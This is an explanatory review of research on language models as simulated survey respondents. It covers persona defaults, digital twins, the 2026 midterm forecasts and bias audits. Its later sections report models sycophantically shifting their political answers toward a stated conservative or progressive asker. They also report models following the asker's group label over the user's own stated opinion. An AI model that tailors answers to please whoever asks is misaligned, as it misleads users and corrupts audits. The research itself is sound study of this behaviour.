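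A model's accurate estimate of how a population would answer doesn't show how the same model will answer when it plays a member of that population. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested three open-weight models on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked each model what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer, and also recorded the probability the model gave to each answer when it responded as a typical person from that country. The two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of the questions. So if a company checks a chatbot's estimates against a survey and then has the chatbot play customers, it still hasn't tested the answers the chatbot gives in that role.

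Liu and colleagues also found that asking models to state a distribution mainly improved their estimates of how spread out people's answers are. On the score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced, where 1 is a perfect match, the stated distributions reached 0.84 to 0.88 and the in-character probabilities 0.77 to 0.80. The two methods came about equally close to the real top answer, but they differed in spread. On a scale where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split, real people averaged 0.77, the stated distributions 0.83 to 0.87 and the in-character probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. The stated distributions therefore made people look slightly more divided than they are, and the in-character probabilities made them look far more united. A campaign that only wants to know which of four options is the most popular may gain little by asking for percentages.

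With the newest models the penalty for answering in character may be smaller. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* expresses accuracy as a number of real people. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error is the same as that of a poll of r people drawn at random:

r = V / G,

where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's average squared error. On a question that splits the public 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people is typically off by about 10 points, since √(0.6 × 0.4 / 23) ≈ 0.10.

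On 961 questions from older surveys, direct estimates by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were worth 23.2 respondents, and the average answer of 16 personas played by the same model was worth 22.0. Using personas lowered the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol from 20.3 to 16.0 and raised it for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, from 7.0 to 7.5. These differences are much smaller than those in the Pew experiment, but the personas still brought no consistent improvement over a single direct question, and they take more computation.

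### What people think other people think

Some questions require estimating a mistaken belief. A campaign may want to know how many voters favor a carbon tax and also how many think that others favor it, because people who believe they are alone tend to keep quiet. Researchers call a belief about what others believe a second-order belief. When voters misjudge how much support the tax has, a model that reports the true level gets their second-order belief wrong.

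*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested such estimates against a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would do so. On average, people underestimated others' willingness by 28.7 percentage points.

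Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed perceived willingness by 7.6 points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, GPT-4o mini by 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.0. When the researchers added the country's actual willingness to the prompt, the errors of Claude and Llama fell to 5.4 points, but those of GPT and Gemini rose to 13.8 and 14.9 because these two models kept their estimates too close to the true figure. Even with all the available information about each country, they predicted misperceptions only about half as large as the real ones.

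Claude's best results were about as good as those of ordinary regressions fitted to other countries in the same survey, which is impressive for a model without such examples. This result also suggests that the task is fairly simple once the true willingness is known, since much of it is subtracting a suitable amount.

Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the survey's results, which were public before the training text of three of the four models ended. Powdthavee and Geiger tested for this by attaching the wrong country's name to a set of figures. The errors changed by less than one point, so the models were evidently using the figures rather than recalling results for the named country. However, those prompts contained the true willingness and much else, and recalled results could have played a larger part when the prompt gave only the country's name.

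The ability carried over to American climate policies, though not for every model. On 24 questions about perceived support for policies such as a carbon tax, Llama was off by 3.7 points on average, Claude by 8.3 and GPT by 17.0. Gemini returned no predictions.

### Groups with no opinion on record

Climate change has a large public record, and the misperception is similar in size and direction in many countries. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, chose four inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, for which no such record exists. They asked 300 people to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that an image brought to mind. Five more samples of 300 people predicted what members of two opposite groups would name, such as Democrats and Republicans or city people and country people. GPT-4o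 mini and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model did both tasks.

The researchers measured how different two groups looked by having a language model guess, from the words alone, which group the words belonged to. A score of 50% means the groups are indistinguishable. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the words of real Democrats and Republicans scored 49%, people's predictions about the two parties scored 65%, and GPT-4o mini's predictions scored 90%. Across all five pairs of groups and both judges, real answers scored between 46% and 60%, people's predictions between 57% and 79%, and the two models' predictions between 71% and almost 100%.

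The models' associations also had little in common with those people had named. People exaggerated weak tendencies, whereas the models produced differences with no basis in the real answers, which Zhao and colleagues call stereotype hallucination. When a model has no information about a group's view, it apparently doesn't default to predicting no difference. A large target effect on a new question could therefore be invented, and only comparing it with real answers can rule that out.

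The set-up made such inventions more likely. The researchers had falsely told the people making predictions that earlier research had found significant differences between the groups, and they gave the models the same prompt. People exaggerated less, so the prompt can't fully explain the models' exaggeration. The format also mattered, because the models had to supply seven words for each group and could not say that the groups would mostly see the same things, as they could have with percentages. Both models were also small and already old. The experiment gives strong reason to be wary of asking a model what a group would typically say, but weaker reason to be wary of asking a current model for percentages.

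### Where the information runs thin

Direct estimates show that large post-trained models contain usable information about what populations think, and that some provide much less of it when answering in character. Even the strongest models have limited information. On the 250 poll questions from October and November 2026 in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, the 16 models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with a typical error of about 7 points on a question that splits people 60 to 40, which is accurate enough for a rough first impression of a national public.

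Within a country, the models estimate differences between groups better than the level of opinion in each group. On questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as surveying 27 members of the group in question, on average over 20 groups. Using the national result for every group was as accurate as surveying 15. For broad groups such as men and women, whose views are close to the national average, using the national result was as accurate as surveying 179 members, while the best model was only as accurate as surveying 34.

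Much of this error is the same for the group and the country, so subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the shared part. Suppose a poll finds that 45% of all voters favor a carbon tax, while the model estimates 55% for all voters and 40% for rural voters. The corrected rural estimate is 45 + (40 − 55) = 30%. This correction raised Claude Fable 5.2's score from 27 group respondents to 116, and putting the real national result into the prompt raised it to 163.

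European data also suggest that models usually get the direction of group differences right. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million published group results to predict how each group departs from a reference distribution. The model got the direction right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well without that training. Imam works for Bineric AI, a company, and most of the test questions came from the same families of surveys as the training data.

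All of these groups are large. For the narrow groups in Doudkin's first test, asking the model directly was slightly less accurate than using the national figures. A campaign interested in, say, young rural women without a degree can't count on models being as accurate for them as they are for women or rural voters.

Models are less accurate on new questions, even when the topic is familiar. In the weekly poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 75 respondents on questions that the pollster asked in more than one week, and as a sample of 28 on questions that it asked only once. The model could not have memorized either set of answers, because they all came after its training, but repeated questions, such as those about a president's approval, have a long history of earlier results. Memory probably inflates scores on older surveys much more than on this poll. The model was as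 accurate as a sample of 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, which researchers cite very often, and as samples of 13 to 79 on the six other survey programs.

The lowest of those scores came from populations that write less of the models' training text. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on American questions from Pew and 45 on the European Social Survey, but only 17 on each of Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which survey Africa and Latin America. Powdthavee and Geiger also found larger errors for poorer countries and countries where fewer people use the internet.

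A model can also score well on a little-documented country by accident. Liu and colleagues asked the post-trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo model for percentages without naming any country. Of the 66 countries and regions, only one matched its answers more closely than Mongolia did. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians happened to spread their answers almost evenly over the options, as the model did. A uniform guess would also have matched them well, so researchers testing such a country need to compare the model's score with that of a uniform guess before they treat a high score as evidence of knowledge.

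## Default views and flattened groups in simulated respondents

A persona prompt describes only a small part of the person the model has to answer as. "You are a rural voter" leaves out the voter's job, commute, church, family and opinion of the governor. The model fills in whatever missing details the question depends on, usually without writing them down, and it tends to fill them in the same way every time, so its default views enter the answers.

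### How a default enters an answer

Let z stand for everything about a person that bears on the question but is missing from the prompt. The share of a group that gives the answer y is

P(y | group) = Σ P(y | group, z) · P(z | group),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. This has the same form as the formula that Argyle and colleagues used, but they took the mix of backgrounds from a survey. Here the model supplies the mix.

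Suppose half of rural voters drive a long way to work, and 80% of them oppose a carbon tax, compared with 40% of the other half. Overall, 60% of rural voters oppose it. If a model asked to play a rural voter always simulates a long-distance driver, its answers will show 80% opposition, even if it represents those drivers accurately. If it also gives the most likely reply every time, its answers will show 100% opposition. With opposition coded as 1 and any other answer as 0, the variance also falls, from 0.24 among real rural voters to 0.16 among the simulated drivers and 0 when every reply is the same.

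A larger sample barely helps, because the model fills the same gaps in the same way for every new simulated respondent. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system of digital twins called THESEUS and found that going from 500 twins to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help, and some made the answers worse. In the 2025 poll comparison described earlier, Verasight also found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the older and smaller GPT-4o mini.

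Models have the most trouble filling gaps in a respondent's description when the known traits usually go with different views. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans. A model given only someone's race and party can fall back on a typical Black voter or a typical Republican, and neither is a good guide to a Black Republican. Companies often suggest simulated respondents for groups that pollsters struggle to reach, but these groups are often small, and the model has little information about them. Kennedy and colleagues also found that changing the order of the facts in a prompt, while keeping the wording the same, could shift the overall result by ten points or more, which suggests that the facts alone did not determine the answers.

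A model's default views can affect its estimates of what other people think, as well as the answers it gives in character. The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House, students decided whether to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Those who agreed thought that 62% of other students would do the same, while those who refused thought that 67% would refuse. The 2024 paper *People Will Agree What I Think*, by Choi, Hong and Kim, reported that several popular language models of the time showed the same effect, and that its strength depended on the style of the prompt.

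That result is less damaging than it sounds. A model trained on what people write may choose an option because it is common, and its estimate of how people answer will then rightly match its own choice. The effect matters when the estimate is wrong and errs toward the model's own choice, which can only be detected by comparing the estimate with real answers.

### Adding detail that the model wrote

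An obvious remedy is to describe each simulated person in more detail. A researcher can take a few facts from the census, have a model expand them into a fuller description of each person, and use the results as persona prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch* (2025). Their simplest personas contained only demographic facts. The others contained increasing amounts of model-written content, starting with objective details, then subjective ones such as political views, and finally a free-form description of the person.

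The results moved further from reality as the model wrote more of the persona. In the simulated 2024 presidential election, personas with free-form descriptions gave the Democratic candidate every state, although Donald Trump won 31 of the 50. Answers to general opinion questions also shifted, for example toward preferring liberal arts degrees to technical ones. The free-form descriptions were unusually cheerful and included little of the hardship of real life.

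When a model invents a biography from someone's age, sex and state, the biography can't contain any information about the population that wasn't already in those three facts or in the model. This is easy to miss because the resulting persona looks more like an individual than a line of census data does. The biography writes down what the model would have assumed anyway, and every later answer has to be consistent with it, so a small tilt in the descriptions can become a large one in the votes. If 55% of a group should be described as moderate or conservative and the model describes only 35% that way, predicting accurately how moderates and conservatives vote won't correct the result.

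Detail from real people, unlike invented detail, adds information, which is why the interviews in the study by Park and colleagues raised accuracy. A company that advertises "rich" personas may be using either kind of detail, and a buyer needs to know which.

### Digital twins

If real detail reduces defaults, digital twins should show them least. They predict individuals better than bare personas do, but they still show some defaults.

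*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes how Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with errors especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a chapter of *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

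Near-universal answers can exaggerate the differences between groups, as with the rural and urban voters earlier. The larger errors for both Republicans and Black adults are more surprising. Most Black Americans vote for Democrats, so a lean toward the Democrats would explain the errors for Republicans better than those for Black adults. A default closer to the views of a particular sort of liberal could misrepresent both groups, because many Black Democrats are religious and hold moderate views on social questions. Pew has a stake in its conclusion, since it conducts polls and considers talking to the public essential to measuring opinion, but the conclusion agrees with results from researchers who have no such stake.

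*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, the twins' answers correlated only 0.20 on average with those of their human counterparts. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same model without any personal data.

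*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* recounts that the original Twin-2K-500 twins matched 72% of people's held-out answers, or 88% of the rate at which people matched themselves. This is compatible with the weak correlation in the new studies, because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, twins that always say yes will be right 70% of the time but give no information about who says no. Correlation is high only if the twins' answers differ from one another in the way the people's answers do. The new studies also covered different outcomes, so harder material may explain part of the drop in performance.

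The study names five distortions:

- Stereotyping: the twins' answers follow a person's demographic group more closely than the person's own answers do.
- Insufficient individuation: the twins of different people are too much alike.
- Representation bias: twins are more accurate for some people than for others, for instance for those with more education and higher incomes.
- Ideological bias: the twins share political leanings that their human counterparts do not.
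- Hyper-rationality: the twins answer more like well-informed, careful reasoners than the people do.

Stereotyping and insufficient individuation can occur together, because a twin can be too similar to other members of its group and too different from members of other groups. Hyper-rationality matters even when a question isn't political. A voter who has never heard of a carbon tax may guess, skip the question or react to the word "tax". A twin that answers as if it understood the policy and had weighed its costs won't reproduce any of these responses, even with more data about the voter's values. This may be why no simulated respondent answered "don't know" to the 2025 question about zoning.

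### Why some studies find larger group differences and others smaller ones

Pew, *When Synthetic Users Fail*, and Suchecki and Florès all found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups. Verasight reports the opposite about THESEUS, which pulled every group toward an even split. Its answers were off by 6.6 points for the whole public, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

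These results are consistent with each other. In the earlier example of rural and urban voters, giving each group's most common answer turned a real 20-point gap into a 100-point gap or no gap, depending on whether the groups shared that answer. A model can also shrink gaps by hedging every respondent's answer toward the middle. Suppose that 90% of one group and 10% of another would answer yes, and the model estimates 76% and 22%. The real gap is 80 points and the simulated one is 54. The model's estimate is 14 points too low for the first group and 12 points too high for the second, but if the groups are equally large, these errors mostly cancel, giving a simulated total of 49% against a real one of 50%. Errors like these could make a system such as THESEUS look twice as accurate for the whole public as for either party.

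*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) shows that the same models exaggerate the differences between groups on some topics and compress them on others. Ratto gave three leading models persona prompts for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. He compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, using questions in seven areas, from health and crime to politics and technology. The models' answers rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

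On specific questions, the models erased differences in reported access to services and other daily experiences, while sharpening some differences by education, sex and race. One reason may be that the groups share a most common answer. Suppose that 90% of people with high incomes and 65% of people with low incomes have a regular doctor. A model that gives the most common answer for each group would give everyone a doctor. On political questions, by contrast, the models may associate a label such as "college graduate" with a well-known position and apply it to nearly everyone in the group.

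The form of the answer probably also matters. When a model picks a single option in character, each group moves toward unanimity. Averaging the probabilities the model gives to each option preserves its uncertainty, but if it is too uncertain about each person, the groups become more alike. In Verasight's election forecast, described below, the researchers used probabilities and found compressed differences between groups. The form of the answer can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ratto found both distortions in a single study.

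Such errors can make a model's answers for specific groups less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, as they did across Ratto's questions. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Ratto's result, which covers broad groups, agrees with Doudkin's first test on narrow ones. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that direct estimates by the best recent models are more accurate than the national average for many groups, so the failure comes more from persona prompting than from the models' lack of knowledge.

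Ratto found that the distortion in simulated group differences changes with the topic, and that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. A researcher who shrinks or stretches the simulated differences to correct for a distortion found in questions about technology could therefore make the answers about health worse.

### The 2026 midterm forecasts

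Post-trained models tend to score left of center on political questionnaires, and the personas in the study by Li and colleagues voted too heavily for Democrats. But of two forecasts of the November 2026 US midterm elections, whose results no model could have memorized, one leaned toward Democrats and the other toward Republicans.

For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated voters in 14 Senate races. They started with a table of how many people in the population have each of 21 million combinations of characteristics, which they had calibrated to the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They drew 1,000 personas per state from the table and recorded the probability that OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave of each persona voting for each of the two candidates. They froze the forecasts five weeks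 before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two candidates, so a lean of 5.7 points means that the forecast overstated the Republican's share of the two-party vote by a little under 3 points. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. Its square is the sum of the squared lean and the squared size of whatever error remains, which makes it possible to separate them:

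√(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 for the simulated voters, and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 for the polls.

The simulated voters did worse than the polls mostly because they leaned further in the same direction. Without their common lean, they would have been less than a point worse.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulated ones do badly. But it published its method, used a recent model, and made its forecasts before the results were known. The comparison covered only fourteen races and relied on preliminary returns from November 5. It does not prove that simulated voters are always worse than polls. It also does not show that the model could have replaced polling, because the model's personas depended on real election results and a real survey of party identification.

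The errors by group suggest where the lean came from. The simulated voters usually got the direction of demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll, but they made the divides too small. They were furthest off for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A strong partisan's vote is easy to predict from party alone. For someone with no firm party, the model has to infer a motive, using personas calibrated to 2024, when voters elected a Republican president. Voters often turn against the president's party in a midterm election, and a forecast tied to the previous election would tend to miss that change. Verasight's test does not isolate this cause, and the polls also missed part of the 2026 shift toward Democrats.

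The academic forecast erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People* (*PS: Political Science & Politics*), Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters for the House of Representatives elections. They based their personas on a theory from survey research that divides answering a question into stages, such as recalling relevant facts and forming a judgment. Each persona had a synthetic biography and memories of important events, and some also saw news. They then used a statistical model to turn the answers into national and district estimates.

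Their estimate put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic facts had given the Democrats a smaller lead, so the added material moved the estimate toward the polling average but far past it. Jonaitis and colleagues name leftward bias as a persistent problem. Personas that formed their judgments from news favored Democrats more than those that relied on memory, although the difference was quite uncertain.

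The polls are an imperfect benchmark here. If House polls had understated the Democrats' lead by 3.8 points, as the Senate polls in Verasight's comparison did, the true lead would have been 12.5 points, and the forecast would have overstated it by about 6 points instead of 10.

The two forecasts are consistent if a default is whatever the model fills in when the prompt leaves something out, rather than a fixed political position. Verasight's prompts described an electorate calibrated to 2024, and the results stayed too close to that election. Jonaitis and colleagues added biographies, memories and news, which gave the model more room to add its own assumptions about the voters, and the results moved left, as they did in the study by Li and colleagues. This is still a hypothesis. The forecasts used different models, elections and methods, and news about an unpopular president could have moved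 real voters too. A fair test would vary one of these factors at a time. Until someone runs that test, a campaign can't correct a simulated poll by adding a few points to the Republican side.

### Life stories written by base models

Defenders of simulated respondents argue that the flattening comes from short persona prompts and post-trained models, and that both are avoidable. They propose having a base model write long life stories and then answer the survey as the person in each story.

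Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues introduced the method in their 2024 paper *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They gave a base model the open prompt "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 continuations. The prompt named no age, race or party, so the model produced whatever sort of person was likely to follow. They then put demographic questions to each story's narrator to learn what sort of person it described. They matched the stories to participants in a real survey, so that the sample had the right mix of people, and placed each story before the survey questions in the prompt.

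In terms of the earlier formula, the method draws a different z for each respondent instead of letting the model assume the same one for all of them. It also puts the story before the demographic label, reversing the usual order. A prompt that begins with "Black Republican" encourages the model to write what it associates with the label, whereas a story that turns out to be about a Black Republican may be mostly about a divorce, a trucking job and a sick parent.

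On three Pew surveys, the stories brought the distribution of answers up to 18% closer to the human one than other ways of describing a persona, and improved measures of consistency by up to 27%. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), a follow-up by Kang, Moon and colleagues, used longer stories written as interview transcripts and tested them on a harder problem, how Democrats and Republicans misjudge one another. A model that has only absorbed the common image of Republicans might answer as a Democrat imagines a Republican would. To pass, the simulated partisans had to hold the same mistaken beliefs about the other party as real ones. The interview-style stories reduced the Wasserstein distance from the human answers by up to 87%, and the simulated gap between how people see their own party and the other one was close to the gap in the original studies.

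This is good evidence that some flattening comes from the method. It also fits the finding by Grief-Albert and colleagues that base models answer in character better than post-trained ones. Li and colleagues also used model-written detail and got worse results, but the two studies don't conflict, because they built their personas differently. Li and colleagues had a post-trained model elaborate on demographic facts, while Moon and colleagues started from varied stories written by a base model and used real demographic data to decide how many of each kind to include.

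The improvements described as "up to" a given percentage are best cases, and a percentage reduction from a poor starting point can still leave a large error. The surveys in the first study were public before the newer models that answered them were trained, so those models might have seen the results. Matching also corrects only the characteristics used to match. If the base model's narrators are unusually reflective for their age and education, because people who write about themselves online tend to be, the matched sample will be too. Neither study forecast the answers to questions that nobody had yet asked, which is the test THESEUS did worst on. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

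## How the asker's identity changes the answer

One sentence about the asker can change a model's answers more than switching models does. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models the same political questions and varied only the asker's stated identity.

### The same questions from a conservative and a progressive

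The researchers used three questionnaires often used to place models politically: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,556 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 first answered all of them with no introduction, giving 9,858 responses. The researchers then chose the 500 panel questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, added the two shorter questionnaires, and asked these 587 questions under six conditions. This added 21,132 responses, for a total of 30,990.

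In the two main conditions, the prompt opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". The question and answer options stayed the same. For each panel question, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether the model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

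| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Nobody stated | 70–77% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By default, the six models were within 7 points of one another, but the conservative asker moved each by 28 to 62 points. All six went from mostly matching Democrats to mostly matching Republicans. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved from left of center to right of center. GPT-4o stayed left of center but moved from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2.

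How much the answers shifted depended on who the asker said they were. When the asker was a university researcher auditing AI, the shares stayed within 5 points of the default. Askers from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative one, produced the same pattern as the party labels but more weakly.

Random variation can't explain the conservative shift, which barely changed when the researchers repeated the main conditions three more times or turned off the randomness in the models' output. The progressive asker brought the answers closer to Democrats' by 0.010 in the first run, on a distance scale from 0 to 1, but the average change over four runs was zero. Törnberg and Schimmel's headline figure, that models moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive, is therefore unreliable, because it divides by a number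 close to zero.

A model could also misread "As a conservative Republican, I want your view," which describes the asker, as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, puts prompts that begin "I am" and "You are" in the same category, although the first describes the asker and the second tells the model whom to play. The think-tank introductions are better evidence of mirroring because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" is hard to mistake for a request to play a conservative, and it still moved the answers to the right. The party labels may have produced larger shifts partly because some models took them as instructions.

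### Why the conservative moved the models further

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model's default answers are already partly adapted to an assumed asker. On their account, a model answers a bare survey question as if a left-leaning researcher were asking, so its answers change little when the asker is progressive and a lot when the asker is conservative.

A simpler account gives the same pattern without any imagined researcher. Put political positions on a scale from −1, the answer a progressive asker would like best, to +1, the answer a conservative would like best. Suppose a model's own default is −L, somewhere on the left, and that it always moves a fraction w of the way toward whoever is asking. Then

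shift toward the progressive = w · (1 − L)

shift toward the conservative = w · (1 + L).

The ratio of the two shifts is (1 + L) / (1 − L), whatever the value of w. With L = 0.78, the model moves about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive, although it gives both askers' views equal weight. The difference arises because the model started much closer to the progressive's position.

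The percentages fit this account, because the two shifts are almost equal as shares of the largest shift possible in each direction. Using the midpoint of each range, the share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats rose from 73.5% to 89% with the progressive asker, which is 58% of the possible increase. It fell from 73.5% to 28.5% with the conservative asker, which is 61% of the possible decrease.

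Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80) and least to the left for the progressive one (r = −0.79). They acknowledge that limited room at the ends of the scale predicts both correlations. They use the correlations as evidence against the idea that training has taught models to resist conservative cues, and the correlations do support that conclusion. But the correlations can't show that the models were answering by default as if the asker leaned left, because a larger L makes the first shift bigger and the second smaller in the simple account too.

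The first correlation is also partly built into the calculation. If B is a model's default lean to the left and C its lean when a conservative asks, the shift is B − C, so B appears in both of the quantities being correlated. Suppose B and C had nothing to do with each other and varied equally from model to model. The correlation between B and B − C would still be

Var(B) / √(Var(B) · (Var(B) + Var(C))) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

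The observed 0.80 is hardly above that. With only six models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, which does not rule out even a true value of zero.

### Whom the models say they are answering

Törnberg and Schimmel's most direct evidence for an imagined asker comes from a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions. Before answering, each model had to state which option the person asking wanted to hear. The researchers then checked whether this was the option Democrats favored most relative to Republicans or the one Republicans favored most relative to Democrats. With no asker described, the models named the Democrats' option 75% of the time and the Republicans' option 11% of the time. They named the Democrats' option 87% of the time with the progressive asker and 19% of the time with the conservative one.

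So the models' stated expectations about an unnamed asker were close to their expectations about a progressive. But the models may have named the answer they would have given anyway. With no information about the asker, a left-leaning model could reasonably predict that the asker wants the same answer it would give by default. The 75% would then be another measurement of the default lean rather than evidence of its cause. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these reports as evidence of how models interpret the prompt, not of the computation behind the answers.

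Two of their smaller tests weaken the imagined-researcher account. In one, the models described the likely asker in their own words. Of the 353 descriptions, 94% used "researcher", "pollster" or something similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format. But this imagined person's politics averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

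In the other, the asker was an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a mailed survey. If the default lean were mostly an attempt to please a liberal academic, describing the asker as a retiree should have removed much of it. That description moved the answers away from the Democrats' by 0.032 and the ordinary American description by 0.035, while the student description made almost no difference. Describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.469 on the same questions. Unless the models also adjust their answers toward a Democrat's to please retirees, most of the default lean does not depend on treating the asker as a researcher.

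The experiment shows that a model's default score measures its answers to an unidentified asker and predicts little about its answers to a declared conservative. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond less to the asker's identity. But readers who subtract a few points because they have read that chatbots lean left will correct in the wrong direction if the asker has mentioned being a Republican.

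### A label and an opinion have different effects

An asker can reveal a political identity, an opinion on the issue, or both. After the role-playing experiment described earlier, Fu and colleagues also tested these signals on 13 models that had not been assigned a role. The models wrote a short opinion on a news item. The prompt described the user as a member of one of nine political groups defined by Pew, included the user's first-person argument for one side, did both, or did neither. The researchers measured each model's response to a signal as the difference between its average scores for the right-leaning and left-leaning versions, on the scale from −10 to +10.

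The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinions. Kimi-K2.5 had a difference of 15.8 points for identity but −5.2 for opinions, where the negative value means that it moved away from what the user had argued. Llama 3.3 70B had 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinions. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore rate Kimi as independent of its users, while one that used only identity labels would understate how much Llama responds to them.

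These models also moved far to the left when they had room. Shifts in Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, the two that responded most to identity, reached 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left. A 7-point shift to the left requires a starting score of −3 or higher on this scale. The news items contained evidence for both sides, so the starting scores were probably closer to the middle than on the partisan Pew questions. These shifts support the view that limited room to move left caused much of the asymmetry in Törnberg and Schimmel's results.

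The two signals together moved the models by less than the sum of their separate effects, and usually by about as much as the stronger one alone. When a user from the group Pew calls Committed Conservatives argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. Their replies followed the group's typical opinion rather than the one the user had just given. So a Republican campaign worker who says they support a carbon tax could receive an answer written for a Republican who opposes it.

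A reply adapted to a user's group label may be harder to recognize as slanted. The language models judging the replies flagged 9% for leaving out one side's facts when the user was unknown, 20% when the user's group was known and 28% when the user had stated an opinion.

The group descriptions included policy positions, so they did not cleanly separate identity from opinion. The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives mentioned abortion, same-sex marriage and military strength. Human ratings of 100 replies agreed only moderately with the judges' ratings (r = 0.63), so small differences between models mean little.

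### Telling deference from reasonable updating

It may be reasonable for a model to change its answer somewhat in response to an asker's opinion, since the opinion can contain information. *BASIL* measures how much of the change comes from the belief itself and how much from the user holding it.

The researchers asked for the probability of an outcome X, such as two negotiators reaching a deal, given some piece of evidence E, such as both being willing to compromise. They asked in three ways:

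- without mentioning anyone's belief,
- after a sentence in which a third party, identified only by a common first name, believes that X will happen because of E,
- after the same sentence with "I believe".

The difference between the last two is the part that depends on the user. They measured this difference in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which give more weight to a change near 0% or 100% than to an equal change near 50%. The figures below convert the average shifts into percentages for an outcome the model would otherwise give a 50% probability.

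| Model | A third party believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |

GPT-4o mini's answers shifted by 10 points in response to the user's belief, and about four fifths of that shift also occurred when the belief belonged to a third party. Without the third-party comparison, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy. For the small Llama model, the entire shift depended on the belief being the user's. All the models in the main comparison responded significantly more to the user's belief than to the third party's, but in the two commercial models the difference was only about 2 points.

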